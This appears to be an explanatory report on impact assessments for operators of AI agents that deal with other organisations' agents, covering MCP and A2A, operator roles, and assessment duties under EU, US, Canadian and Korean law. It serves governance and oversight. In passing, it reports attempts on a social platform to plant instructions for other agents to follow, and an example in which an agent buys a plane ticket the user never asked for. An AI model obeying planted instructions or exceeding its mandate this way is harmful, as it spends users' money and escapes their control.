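# Impact assessment for operators of interoperating AI agents

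## AI agents, their operators and the purpose of an impact assessment

An impact assessment is a documented study of a system's likely effects on people, organisations and society, written before the system goes into use and updated afterwards. Planners have long written such studies for roads and dams, and public bodies later adopted them for databases of personal information and for decision-making algorithms. Impact assessments now cover AI agents as well.

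An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing steps, carrying them out through other software and reacting to the results. The organisation that deploys one has to work out whom the agent could affect and how, and the law sometimes requires it to record its findings. A regulator may then have to judge that record. Both tasks are harder when the agent interacts with agents and services that other organisations run, because its effects then depend partly on software that the deploying organisation does not control.

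### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. Granados (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that looks after open standards for agents, described what this means in practice: the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one by one, opening the calendar, creating the ticket, sending the email. An agent takes over the carrying out. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, treat a repeating loop as the mark of an agent. The model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. An agent with the job of booking a meeting room might try one room, get an error because a colleague already has it, and try the next. ("Plan" is shorthand. Reid and colleagues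 use the word for outputs that would look like planning if a person had produced them, and do not imply that the mechanism resembles human thought.)

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parts of an AI agent that surround its model. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier exchanges or outside sources. Tools let the model act on other systems, such as by writing to a database or making a payment. Access controls, automatic guardrails and human approvals restrict what the agent does, and logs record its actions.

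IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action space and its autonomy, and this distinction matters more to an assessor than the agent's parts. The action space is the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is its freedom to decide how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved, from approving every action to checking a log afterwards. The two vary separately. An agent that can only read a stock database cannot alter it, even if it is free to choose what to read. An agent with payment rights can spend real money by mistake even if it follows a strict script. Some agents have a whole computer and browser as their main tool, so their action space includes anything a person could do by clicking and typing.

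### How agents come to deal with one another

Two agents interoperate when one can affect what the other does or knows. Reid and colleagues count any channel, such as a structured call from one program to another, a message in plain English, or a file that both agents read and write. The connection can be unintended. Two colleagues' assistants interoperate if they edit the same calendar. Rival sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace also interoperate, because they adjust their prices many times a day in response to each other's live prices, even if they never exchange a message.

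Deliberate connections increasingly run over two open protocols. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to tools and data. A firm that offers its booking system through an MCP server makes it available to agents with an MCP client, without new code for each pairing. In the version of 28 July 2026, every request is self-contained and names the client that sent it, and a tool can pause partway through to ask the user for confirmation or a missing detail. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced that version, reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main developer kits. That figure is a fair measure of developers' interest, but it doesn't reliably show how many agents are in use.

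The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the exchange. The receiving agent publishes an "agent card" at a fixed web address, a file that states who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The other agent reads the card and sends a message, which usually opens a task with its own identifier. The task passes through named states such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "rejected", and the sender receives any output.

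Beyond that, the sender sees nothing of the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. This is by design, as an early specification of A2A listed among its primary goals letting agents cooperate without access to one another's internal state. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added signed cards for verifying identity, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). A valid signature helps establish who published a card, but it is not evidence that the agent behaves as the card describes.

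An agent that accepts a task over A2A will often call tools over MCP to carry it out, so a single delegation can reach services that the delegating organisation does not know about.

### The parties

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a GPT-4-era OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides the people behind an agent into a model developer, a system deployer and a user, with third parties outside these roles. In its example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI trains the model and runs the infrastructure, an app developer writes the system prompt and the interface, and a customer tells the assistant which meetings to arrange. OpenAI and the app developer share the role of deployer.

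An impact assessment needs a finer division of roles, because one firm often builds an agent and another deploys it. For example, a hospital might buy disposable gloves through an agent.

| Party | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Supplies the language model | The company that trained the model |
| System provider | Supplies the finished agent system | A software firm that sells purchasing agents |
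| Operator | Puts the agent to use and sets its task and permissions | The hospital |
| User | Gives the agent a particular job | A purchasing clerk |
| Counterparty | Deals with the agent from outside, in person or through a counterparty agent | A wholesaler with its own sales agent |
| Affected third party | Bears a consequence without being the operator, its user or its counterparty | A care home that finds the gloves sold out |

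One organisation can hold several of these roles. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both system provider and operator.

People often disagree about who could have prevented a given harm. In another of Shavit and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have made the purchases themselves, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can blame the others, which is why Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. An operator cannot put the airline's safeguard in place or rely on the airline to do so.

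"Operator" has a wider meaning in the European Union's AI Act, where it covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the umbrella term lets lawmakers write common provisions for all these roles and still give each its own duties. Under the Act, the hospital in the example is a "deployer", an organisation using an AI system under its authority.

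### Three settings, and where agents were in mid-2026

How much an operator can find out and control depends on the governance its agent shares with the agents it meets. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum governance that any two agents have in common.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent involved. For example, a company's IT help desk might use one agent to sort employees' tickets and another to reset passwords, and the company can change or stop either.

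Governance becomes federated when agents from several organisations interact under agreed common rules, which the participants write together or a platform sets for them. An example would be a retailer's purchasing agent negotiating with a supplier's agent under a standing agreement. Each firm governs its own agent and relies on the agreement for the rest.

In an open environment, agents deal with unknown counterparties, and no authority oversees both sides. For example, a shop's customer-service agent on a public website may receive a refund request from a stranger's personal agent, perhaps one that runs on the open-source OpenClaw software. The counterparty may also be hostile. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that documented 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts for other agents to follow.

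Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters the federated or open setting by choosing to operate there, but this is in tension with their own caution about customer-facing systems. A company may build an agent for human customers and classify it under singular governance. If a customer then sends an agent instead, an independently governed agent has joined the system without any new decision by the company. An operator does better to classify its agent by who or what it could interact with, rather than by its intended users.

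Planned meetings of this kind were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and concluded that "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". Companies had several agents but were not connecting them across business functions. Coding tools were an exception, since they start helper agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. Office assistants also sometimes encountered each other in shared documents. Companies tightly limited their outward-facing agents to jobs such as extracting data from submitted forms or answering queries from a handbook, and often only one agent was active at a time.

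The promoters of A2A describe more activity. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) announced production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations. The Agentic AI Foundation points to Huawei, whose phone assistant Celia hands tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. These accounts and the Gradient Institute's can both be true. Supporting a standard takes a company little effort, and the Linux Foundation's announcement gives no count of live connections between organisations. The Gradient Institute spoke to a selection of firms in a fast-moving market.

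Reid and colleagues' examples of trade between companies suggest that agents still dealt mostly with people. Pactum's agents negotiated with suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's agents negotiated freight rates with carriers, but the suppliers were human and so were most of the carriers. Consumers' agents, however, had begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. Many operators writing an assessment in 2026 therefore have an agent that mostly deals with people today but may encounter other agents without notice.

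### What sets an impact assessment apart

*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), a study of music listeners that also reviews the field, quotes a minimal definition of impact assessment as "the process of identifying the future consequences of a current or proposed action." Organisations already produce several documents that resemble impact assessments but serve other purposes.

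A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do on set tasks, or how reliably it does them. The hospital might learn from one that its agent completes nine test orders in ten, but still not know who would be harmed when the tenth fails. A risk register lists hazards, with a likelihood, a severity and a responsible manager for each. Firms generally keep one to protect themselves, so a harm that falls entirely on a care home may never be listed. An audit examines what an organisation has already done. *Rebuilding Trust* (2021) contrasts this with advance assessment in the case of privacy.

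The AI Act defines a conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements for such systems. The same product can pass and then be used in a hundred organisations, with different people exposed in each, and only an assessment of the particular use will identify those people. An operator can and should use all of these documents as evidence.

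### Where the method comes from, and what it presupposes

Impact assessment grew out of environmental law. The United States' National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before starting them. The International Association for Impact Assessment has discussed the practice worldwide since 1980. Assessments of social, cultural and human rights effects followed. Privacy law then extended the practice to software. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an assessment before personal data is used in high-risk ways.

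In 2018 Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute in New York applied the idea of environmental impact assessment to algorithms. According to *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022), they valued the environmental procedure because it let the public and outside experts engage with complex technical questions, and they wanted agencies to develop algorithms through the same kind of exchange.

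Environmental impact assessment has a mixed record. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) concludes from it that who must answer to whom matters more than what the document must contain. American developers had long sited harmful projects in poor and already polluted neighbourhoods. Agencies had to consider environmental justice only after public anger and lawsuits led to an executive order, and a better template alone would not have brought about that change. Algorithmic impact assessment faces a similar danger, since many researchers, according to *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (2022), regard the tools as a legal checkbox more than a guide to design.

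The method also carries assumptions from its origins in construction. It assumes that an assessor can describe the activity, identify those it affects, list the effects and weigh them at least roughly, all while the decision is still open. For a planned motorway, the route is on a map, the neighbours have addresses, engineers can estimate the noise and dust, and construction has not started. Each of these assumptions is doubtful when an agent deals with other organisations' agents.

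The assumption that Reid and colleagues examine most directly is that an activity can be fully described in advance. They write that conventional risk management requires each new activity to be assessed before launch, with its scope fully enumerated. Nobody can enumerate what a general-purpose agent might do, and many such systems never leave the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent's actions until a traditional assessment fits, which rules out the more flexible uses.

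An operator can easily identify the people its agent affects directly, but will find it hard to identify those affected indirectly. The hospital knows its clerk and its wholesaler, but it has no list of the wholesaler's other customers. The care home, in turn, has no reason to suspect that a hospital's software had anything to do with its empty shelf.

To weigh effects, an operator needs some idea of both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the two. Motorway engineers can consult decades of measurements from other roads, but Reid and colleagues describe real-world data on agent failures as scarce, with public databases recording mostly the dramatic cases. An operator may therefore be able to say how bad a mistaken order would be but have little basis for estimating how often to expect one.

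Software suppliers now build agents into everyday office products, which, as Reid and colleagues observe, puts the technology in the hands of non-technical staff by default. After a routine update, an organisation can find an agent at work in its calendars and documents without anyone having decided to put it there. The open decision may therefore not be the safest of the four, even though it allows an operator to assess before launch.

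## When the law already requires an operator to make an assessment

The law may require an operator to make one assessment, several or none. This usually depends on the field in which the agent works, such as hiring or lending, and on the personal data it handles. Some duties also depend on what kind of organisation the operator is. Contact with other organisations' agents seldom affects whether an assessment is required, so an agent can deal with dozens of unknown counterparties without triggering any duty to assess.

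The table compares the main duties in the European Union, North America and South Korea. "High-risk" is the AI Act's label for systems in certain sensitive uses and regulated products. In EU privacy law, a "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data.

| Duty | Who must act | Trigger | Required content | Who sees it | When to redo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
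| EU fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27), from 2 December 2027 | Public bodies; private providers of public services; users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance | First use of a high-risk system in a listed field, except critical infrastructure | Process and purpose; period and frequency of use; groups affected; risks to them; human oversight; response to harm, including complaints | The market surveillance authority, which receives the results | When any element is out of date |
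| EU data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Controllers | Processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms | Processing and purposes; necessity and proportionality; risks; safeguards | The data protection authority, on request or when a high risk remains | When the risk changes |
| US federal AI impact assessment (OMB memorandum M-25-21, April 2025) | Federal agencies | AI output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | Purpose and benefit; data and model quality; potential impacts; costs; independent review; signed acceptance of risk | A reviewer within the agency and the official who accepts the risk | On a schedule set in the assessment |
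| Colorado impact assessment (SB 24-205, as enacted in 2024) | Deployers, with exemptions for some small ones | AI is a substantial factor in a consequential decision, for example on jobs, housing or credit | Purpose; discrimination risks; data; performance; monitoring | The attorney general, on request | Yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial modification |
| California risk assessment (privacy regulations finalised in September 2025) | Businesses that the state's privacy act covers | Significant privacy risk, including automated technology for significant decisions | Purpose; data; benefits; harms; safeguards | The state privacy agency, which receives a summary and can request the whole | Every three years, and within 45 days of a material change |
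| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | A system makes or supports an administrative decision | Scored questionnaire on the system, its data, its effects and the safeguards | The public | When the system's functions or scope change |
| South Korea's impact assessment (AI Basic Act, Article 35), since January 2026 | Businesses that offer products or services using high-impact AI | Listed fields, including hiring, lending and healthcare | Effects on people's fundamental rights | No general duty to publish | No fixed interval |

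An operator that falls under none of these can still follow the voluntary standard ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on AI impact assessments.

### The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 applies only if the system is high-risk and the operator belongs to one of the groups that the article names.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two routes by which a system can be high-risk. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device or lift, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education and migration. Article 27 applies only to Annex III uses other than critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's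 *Article 27* page.

The provider classifies the system, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act. A provider may conclude that a system in an Annex III field is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It must document that conclusion before launch, and national authorities can ask to see the document. An operator would do well to ask for it too before relying on the provider's conclusion.

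The duty to make an assessment applies to operators that are public bodies, that are private organisations providing public services, or that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page links public services to areas such as healthcare, education, social services and housing. A private hospital that screens job applicants with an agent therefore appears to have to make an assessment, while a private retailer using the same agent does not, because the wording depends on what kind of body the deployer is.

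Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, criticise this exclusion of private employers. They also object that Article 27 provides for periodic assessment, whereas an agent's decisions can shift with use and so need continuous monitoring. Article 27 does require an update when any element of the assessment goes out of date, but an operator that isn't monitoring its agent may not notice the change.

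The operator has to identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific risks to each, taking into account the provider's information. Risks from other organisations' agents belong in this part of the assessment if they could harm those groups, although the article does not mention them. The provider's information may be of little help with these risks. Maartje Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Mila AI institute in Quebec, points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that providers cannot document behaviour that arises only when their system interacts with systems they do not control.

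After completing the assessment, the operator notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Public authorities must also register their use of the system in an EU database and include a summary of the findings. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get the documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work.

Article 26 applies more widely, to every deployer of a high-risk system, including the private retailer, but it does not require an impact assessment. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers that they are using such a system (National Law Review, 2026). An operator that does all this will have much of the evidence it needs for an impact assessment.

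### When the EU duties start

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force. Its Official Journal text, on EUR-Lex, moves the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The recitals explain that technical standards and national authorities were late. Most of the standards were still missing in October 2026. The first one on high-risk systems appeared that month, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. Operators should not count on a further delay, because the new dates are fixed and, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses, do not depend on the standards being ready.

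The Omnibus also simplifies the assessment. An operator that has already covered a point in its data protection impact assessment can refer to the relevant part or copy it. The EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire template, possibly as an automated tool.

Systems already in use get a grace period. If a high-risk system goes into service before the relevant start date, the Act's rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The recitals count this by type and model, from the first unit on the EU market. A bank that installs a credit-scoring agent in 2028 may therefore owe no assessment if the provider first sold the same version in 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. (The Commission's draft guidelines, written before the Omnibus was final, still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for the grace period.)

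It is unclear how this will work for agents. A provider may swap the underlying model or add tools several times a year, and either could count as a significant change of design. Nugteren raises a similar problem with the Act's term "substantial modification". The term assumes separate, identifiable changes, but an agent with memory may adapt continuously. An operator that relies on the grace period should at least record which version it uses and what has changed.

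### General-purpose agents and linked agents

Many agents are sold for no particular field, which makes them harder to classify. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Under the draft guidelines, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples promote them.

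An operator that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that is not high-risk legally becomes its provider and takes on a provider's much heavier duties. For example, a personnel department might tell its AI office assistant to rank job applicants. The Omnibus obliges the original provider to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. An operator that ignores such a restriction could therefore have a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to meet them.

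The most relevant part of the draft guidelines for interoperating agents covers systems made of several components. Suppose that one agent extracts qualifications from CVs, a second checks them against professional registers and a third ranks the applicants. Even if the first two look harmless on their own, the Commission would treat all three as a single high-risk system, because together they materially influence a decision about a person. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, says the aim is to stop companies avoiding the rules by splitting a system up. The principle covers agents that coordinate through linked actions, provided that these, in the wording quoted by the compliance firm Enzai, "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose". The law firm Freshfields notes a limited exception for genuinely separable components with strictly procedural or preparatory functions.

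BSA, the software companies' trade association, objects to the rule. It argues that a low-risk system should not become high-risk because another company builds it into something else, since the original supplier has no control over that change and may not know about it. This objection is fair for the firm that sells the register-checking agent, but less persuasive for the employer that assembled the three agents. The employer knows what they do together, and without the rule it could divide the work until no single part looked high-risk.

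Even in its strict form, the rule covers only agents that share a high-risk purpose. Nugteren notes that it misses collective risks from agents under separate control when no single configuration has such a purpose. For example, the hospital's purchasing agent and the wholesaler's sales agent each serve an ordinary commercial purpose, so they would not be high-risk, separately or together, even if their dealings left a care home without gloves.

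The guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026. According to the compliance-software vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But market surveillance authorities are likely to start from it, so an operator that departs from it should write down why.

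### The data protection impact assessment

Operators in the EU already have to comply with Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The article gives three cases in which an assessment is always due:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records;
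- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area.

For other cases, European data protection authorities have published nine signs of high risk, including new technology, sensitive data and people in a weak position, such as employees. An operator usually has to make an assessment when two of these signs are present. An agent that reads documents and stores what it finds can easily show two of them.

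The controller must consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and where appropriate seek the views of the people whose data it will process. If the assessment still shows a high risk after safeguards, the controller must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. It does not have to publish the assessment.

According to Freshfields, the GDPR assessment concentrates on risks connected with personal data, whereas the Article 27 assessment also includes other fundamental rights, such as access to justice. Neither is designed to cover a purely commercial harm, such as the care home's inability to buy gloves. The care home is an organisation, and the purchasing agent never handled its data or that of anyone there.

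### Duties outside the European Union

The US federal memorandum, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), binds government agencies, not private companies. It presumes that certain uses, such as screening people for jobs, are high-impact. An agency must complete the assessment before deployment, although its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in a particular case. The memorandum may affect suppliers indirectly, when an agency asks them for test results or data descriptions for its assessment.

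For private companies, assessment requirements come from state law. California's regulations cover automated technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. A business must assess new processing before it begins. It has until the end of 2027 to assess processing that was already under way when the regulations took effect in January 2026. Colorado's 2024 law would have gone further by requiring yearly assessments from deployers, but the legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. An operator in Colorado should check the current statute before relying on any part of the 2024 version.

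Canada has the most mechanical procedure. A federal department answers a questionnaire about its planned system, and the answers produce a risk score, which good safeguards can lower by 15 per cent. The score places the system in one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as independent peer review and a final decision made by a human. The department must then publish the assessment, which gives outsiders more to examine than any other duty in the table does. However, the score leaves out any risk the questionnaire doesn't ask about, which is a clear weakness when the system is an agent.

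South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes a softer duty, requiring businesses only to "endeavour" to assess the effects of high-impact AI on fundamental rights. It encourages assessment by having public bodies give priority to assessed products when they buy. The duty applies to businesses that offer products or services with such AI, so a company that only uses a purchased hiring tool for its own staff may fall outside it.

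### Three agents compared

These duties fall unevenly across three common kinds of agent: one that screens job applicants, one that buys supplies and one that runs an employee's mailbox. Except where noted, the table assumes that each agent does only that job and that its operator is the kind of organisation the law in question covers.

| Duty | Screens applicants | Buys supplies | Runs a mailbox |
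|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Yes for public bodies and private providers of public services; no for other employers | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Yes, in nearly all cases | Unlikely | Likely, especially if many employees use it |
| US federal memorandum | Yes | Usually no | Usually no |
| California | Yes, if it largely replaces human judgement | Usually no | Depends on the data |
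| Canada | Yes, if it supports the hiring decision | Possibly, if it helps to award a contract | Usually no |
| South Korea | Expected of businesses that offer the agent | No | No |

The purchasing agent triggers the fewest duties, although it is the most likely to negotiate with other companies' agents. The screening agent triggers the most, even if it works alone on a folder of CVs. The table would stay the same if the wholesaler replaced its human salesperson with a sales agent. Nugteren locates the AI Act's recognition that systems interact in Article 72, which requires providers, but not operators, to analyse interactions as part of their monitoring after launch.

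A small change in an agent's task can bring it under Annex III, even if the software and the counterparties' agents stay the same. If the hospital lets its purchasing agent book temporary nurses as well as gloves, and the agent chooses between individual nurses, it is selecting people for work and probably falls under Annex III.

The mailbox agent can become high-risk with even less notice. The emails it handles may include a colleague's sick note or a customer's complaint, so the case for a data protection assessment is strong from the start. If a manager then asks it which team members answer their emails slowest, it is evaluating workers' performance, which is another Annex III use. Whether that makes the agent high-risk depends partly on how the provider described its purpose. An operator can reduce the uncertainty by telling staff which requests are off limits and blocking them where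 possible.

### How far organisations comply

The clearest evidence on compliance comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to help choose candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit covers one kind of harm, so it is narrower than an impact assessment, but it also relies on the operator to recognise that the duty applies.

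In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. An ordinary job-seeker could therefore find a published audit for fewer than one in twenty of the employers.

The study could not show how many of the employers without a published audit were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An employer that published no audit might have no such tool, might have judged that its tool falls outside the law, or might have ignored the duty. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance".

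Enforcement did little to resolve it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had also received only two complaints about such tools in two years. Complaints are a poor way to find these violations, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved.

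Compliance is harder to judge in Canada, where federal departments had published only a few dozen Algorithmic Impact Assessments by late 2025, when the government's first register of AI systems listed more than 400. Many of those systems, such as translation or transcription tools, make no decisions about people and so need no assessment. The number of missing assessments is therefore at most the difference between the two figures, and could be far smaller.

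Article 27 of the AI Act will have no track record until after December 2027. Breaches of the deployer duties in Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Article 27 is not on the list of provisions with that ceiling, so the penalty for skipping an assessment is less certain and depends on national law. As in New York, an authority that receives no assessment from an operator may be unable to tell whether the operator owed one. An operator that concludes it owes none can avoid suspicion by recording the decision, the reasons for it and the changes of task that would reopen it.

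## Describing the agent, what it can reach and whom it could affect

Whichever law or standard an assessment follows, it starts with a description of the agent. The later parts, on harms, tests and limits, can cover only what the description includes. If the hospital's description stops at the wholesaler's ordering page, the assessment will leave out how a large order affects the care home.

### The description step by step

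An operator can work through ten items, roughly in this order.

1. Purpose and alternatives. State the job, what the agent must not do, and why a simpler tool would not suffice. The test in the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies written with the consultancy Capgemini, is whether the operator can define success without specifying every step. A rule that reorders gloves when stock falls below 200 boxes needs no agent. Choosing a substitute when the usual glove has sold out might.
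2. Model, version and supplier. Name the model provider and the system provider, give version numbers, and record who can change either product and with how much notice.
3. Tools and credentials. List each tool, who maintains it and whose account the agent uses. Reid and colleagues advise against shared or borrowed accounts, because an investigator may then be unable to trace an action to an accountable person. For every MCP connection, the World Economic Forum wants the operator to record its scope and the conditions for revoking it.
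4. Read and write access. For each system, separate what the agent can see from what it can change, and ask what a change sets in motion. Correcting a stock count alters one database, but placing an order commits the hospital to pay.
5. Data. Record what kinds of data the agent receives, what it sends out, to whom and to which countries. Even a request for a quote, with no personal data in it, can reveal how short of gloves the hospital is.
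6. Memory. State what the agent keeps between sessions and for how long. Memory can change behaviour without any new instruction. An agent with a record of one late delivery may stop ordering from that supplier, although no manager decided on it.
7. Power to delegate. Record whether the agent can start other agents or hand them work, how many, and with what permissions. Under the World Economic Forum's rule, an agent working for another has only the permissions that both hold. If the purchasing agent can spend €5,000 and passes a job to a helper with a €20,000 limit, the helper can spend €5,000 on that job. The hospital can enforce this on its own agents but not on the wholesaler's.
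8. Known and possible counterparties. Start with the contracts, then take each channel through which a message can reach the agent and ask who could send one. IMDA recommends a technique called taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system, and the same map helps to find unexpected counterparties. "Person or agent, unknown" is a legitimate entry. As Reid and colleagues point out, a company can offer agents an interface of their own, but it cannot stop an undeclared agent from using the one for humans.
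9. Human approval points. For each action that waits for approval, name the approver and say what happens if nobody answers. Estimate the number of requests a day as well, since a person with hundreds to clear will soon approve them by reflex.
10. People affected. Include those who use the agent, those who deal with it, those whose data it handles, and those who depend on something it can change or use up. For the purchasing agent, this last group includes nurses, patients and the wholesaler's other customers, who may never hear of the hospital's software. If the operator cannot name them, a category and a rough number will do.

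The description covers one use of an agent. If the hospital also uses the same product to book temporary nurses, it needs a second description, because the permissions, counterparties and people at risk are different.

### Singapore's two axes and its risk factors

IMDA's distinction between action space and autonomy summarises much of this list. An agent with a narrow action space has only sandboxed tools, which cannot affect any other system. A wider action space includes the organisation's internal systems, and an even wider one includes external services.

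For autonomy, IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action, approve significant steps such as any payment, approve only critical steps such as payments above a set amount, or observe and audit afterwards. A purchasing agent that asks permission only for orders above €5,000 is at the third level.

Version 1.5 of the framework, published in May 2026 and updated in June, also gives factors that affect a harm's severity (its impact) or likelihood.

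| Factor | Affects | Question for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Impact | How much error does the work tolerate, and how many critical processes depend on the agent? |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Can the agent see personal or confidential data, and does its memory keep them? |
| Access to external systems | Impact | Could it leak data to outside systems or overload them with requests? |
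| Scope of actions | Impact | Can it change things or only read them? Does it have a few set tools or a whole computer? |
| Reversibility | Impact | Can the operator easily undo an action, or does the action trigger an obligation such as a contract? |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Does the agent follow a set procedure or choose its own steps? |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | How many steps does the task take, and how much analysis does each need? |
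| Access to external systems | Likelihood | What outside content reaches the agent, and who maintains the source? |
| External provider or operator | Likelihood | If another organisation supplies or runs the agent, how much can the operator see and control? |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Do several agents make decisions, hand over work or feed results back to one another? |

The last two factors are new in version 1.5, which draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. The two axes also appear in the table, where a larger action space makes failure more serious and more autonomy makes it more likely.

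IMDA attaches no weights or thresholds to the factors, so two assessors could give the same answers and still disagree about the risk. In one of its case studies, Dayos, a business software firm, filled that gap by scoring each type of internal IT request by the severity of a mistake, its reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent now resolves about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It proposes fixes for another 30 per cent, which an engineer must approve, and does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes.

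This scheme suits Dayos because the company that makes the mistake can also undo it. Reversibility is harder to judge when the effects extend beyond the organisation. A glove order looks reversible to the hospital if the wholesaler accepts returns, but returning the gloves doesn't help a care home that ran out in the meantime. An operator should therefore assess reversibility separately for each group of people affected.

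### Three published forms compared

Operators can use an existing layout. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers effects on individuals and societies. The World Economic Forum's guide contains an "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile", a seven-section record of what an agent may do in one workflow. Microsoft's *AI Agent Impact Assessment Template* is a shorter form for agents in high-risk settings.

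| | ISO/IEC 42005 | World Economic Forum profile | Microsoft template |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent and its reach | Models used; complexity and constraints of the deployment environment | Tools, permissions, memory, limits on starting other agents | Purpose, types of decision, data sources and outputs |
| Human approval | Could go under measures to address harms | Register of consequential events, each with a checkpoint and an approver | List of actions that need approval, with approvers |
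| People beyond the operator | Directly affected and other relevant interested parties | Stakeholders; consequential events that affect external parties | "Downstream affected parties"; whether outputs have external recipients |
| Other organisations' agents | No separate heading | One of three deployment levels; MCP connections | Tick-boxes for insecure communication between agents and for cascading failures |

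All three have room for people outside the organisation, but none has a field for counterparty agents. The World Economic Forum comes closest with its three deployment levels, which largely match the singular, federated and open settings. The level records the kind of setting but not whom the agent meets there, so a hospital that trades with one wholesaler could enter the same level as a hospital that trades with forty.

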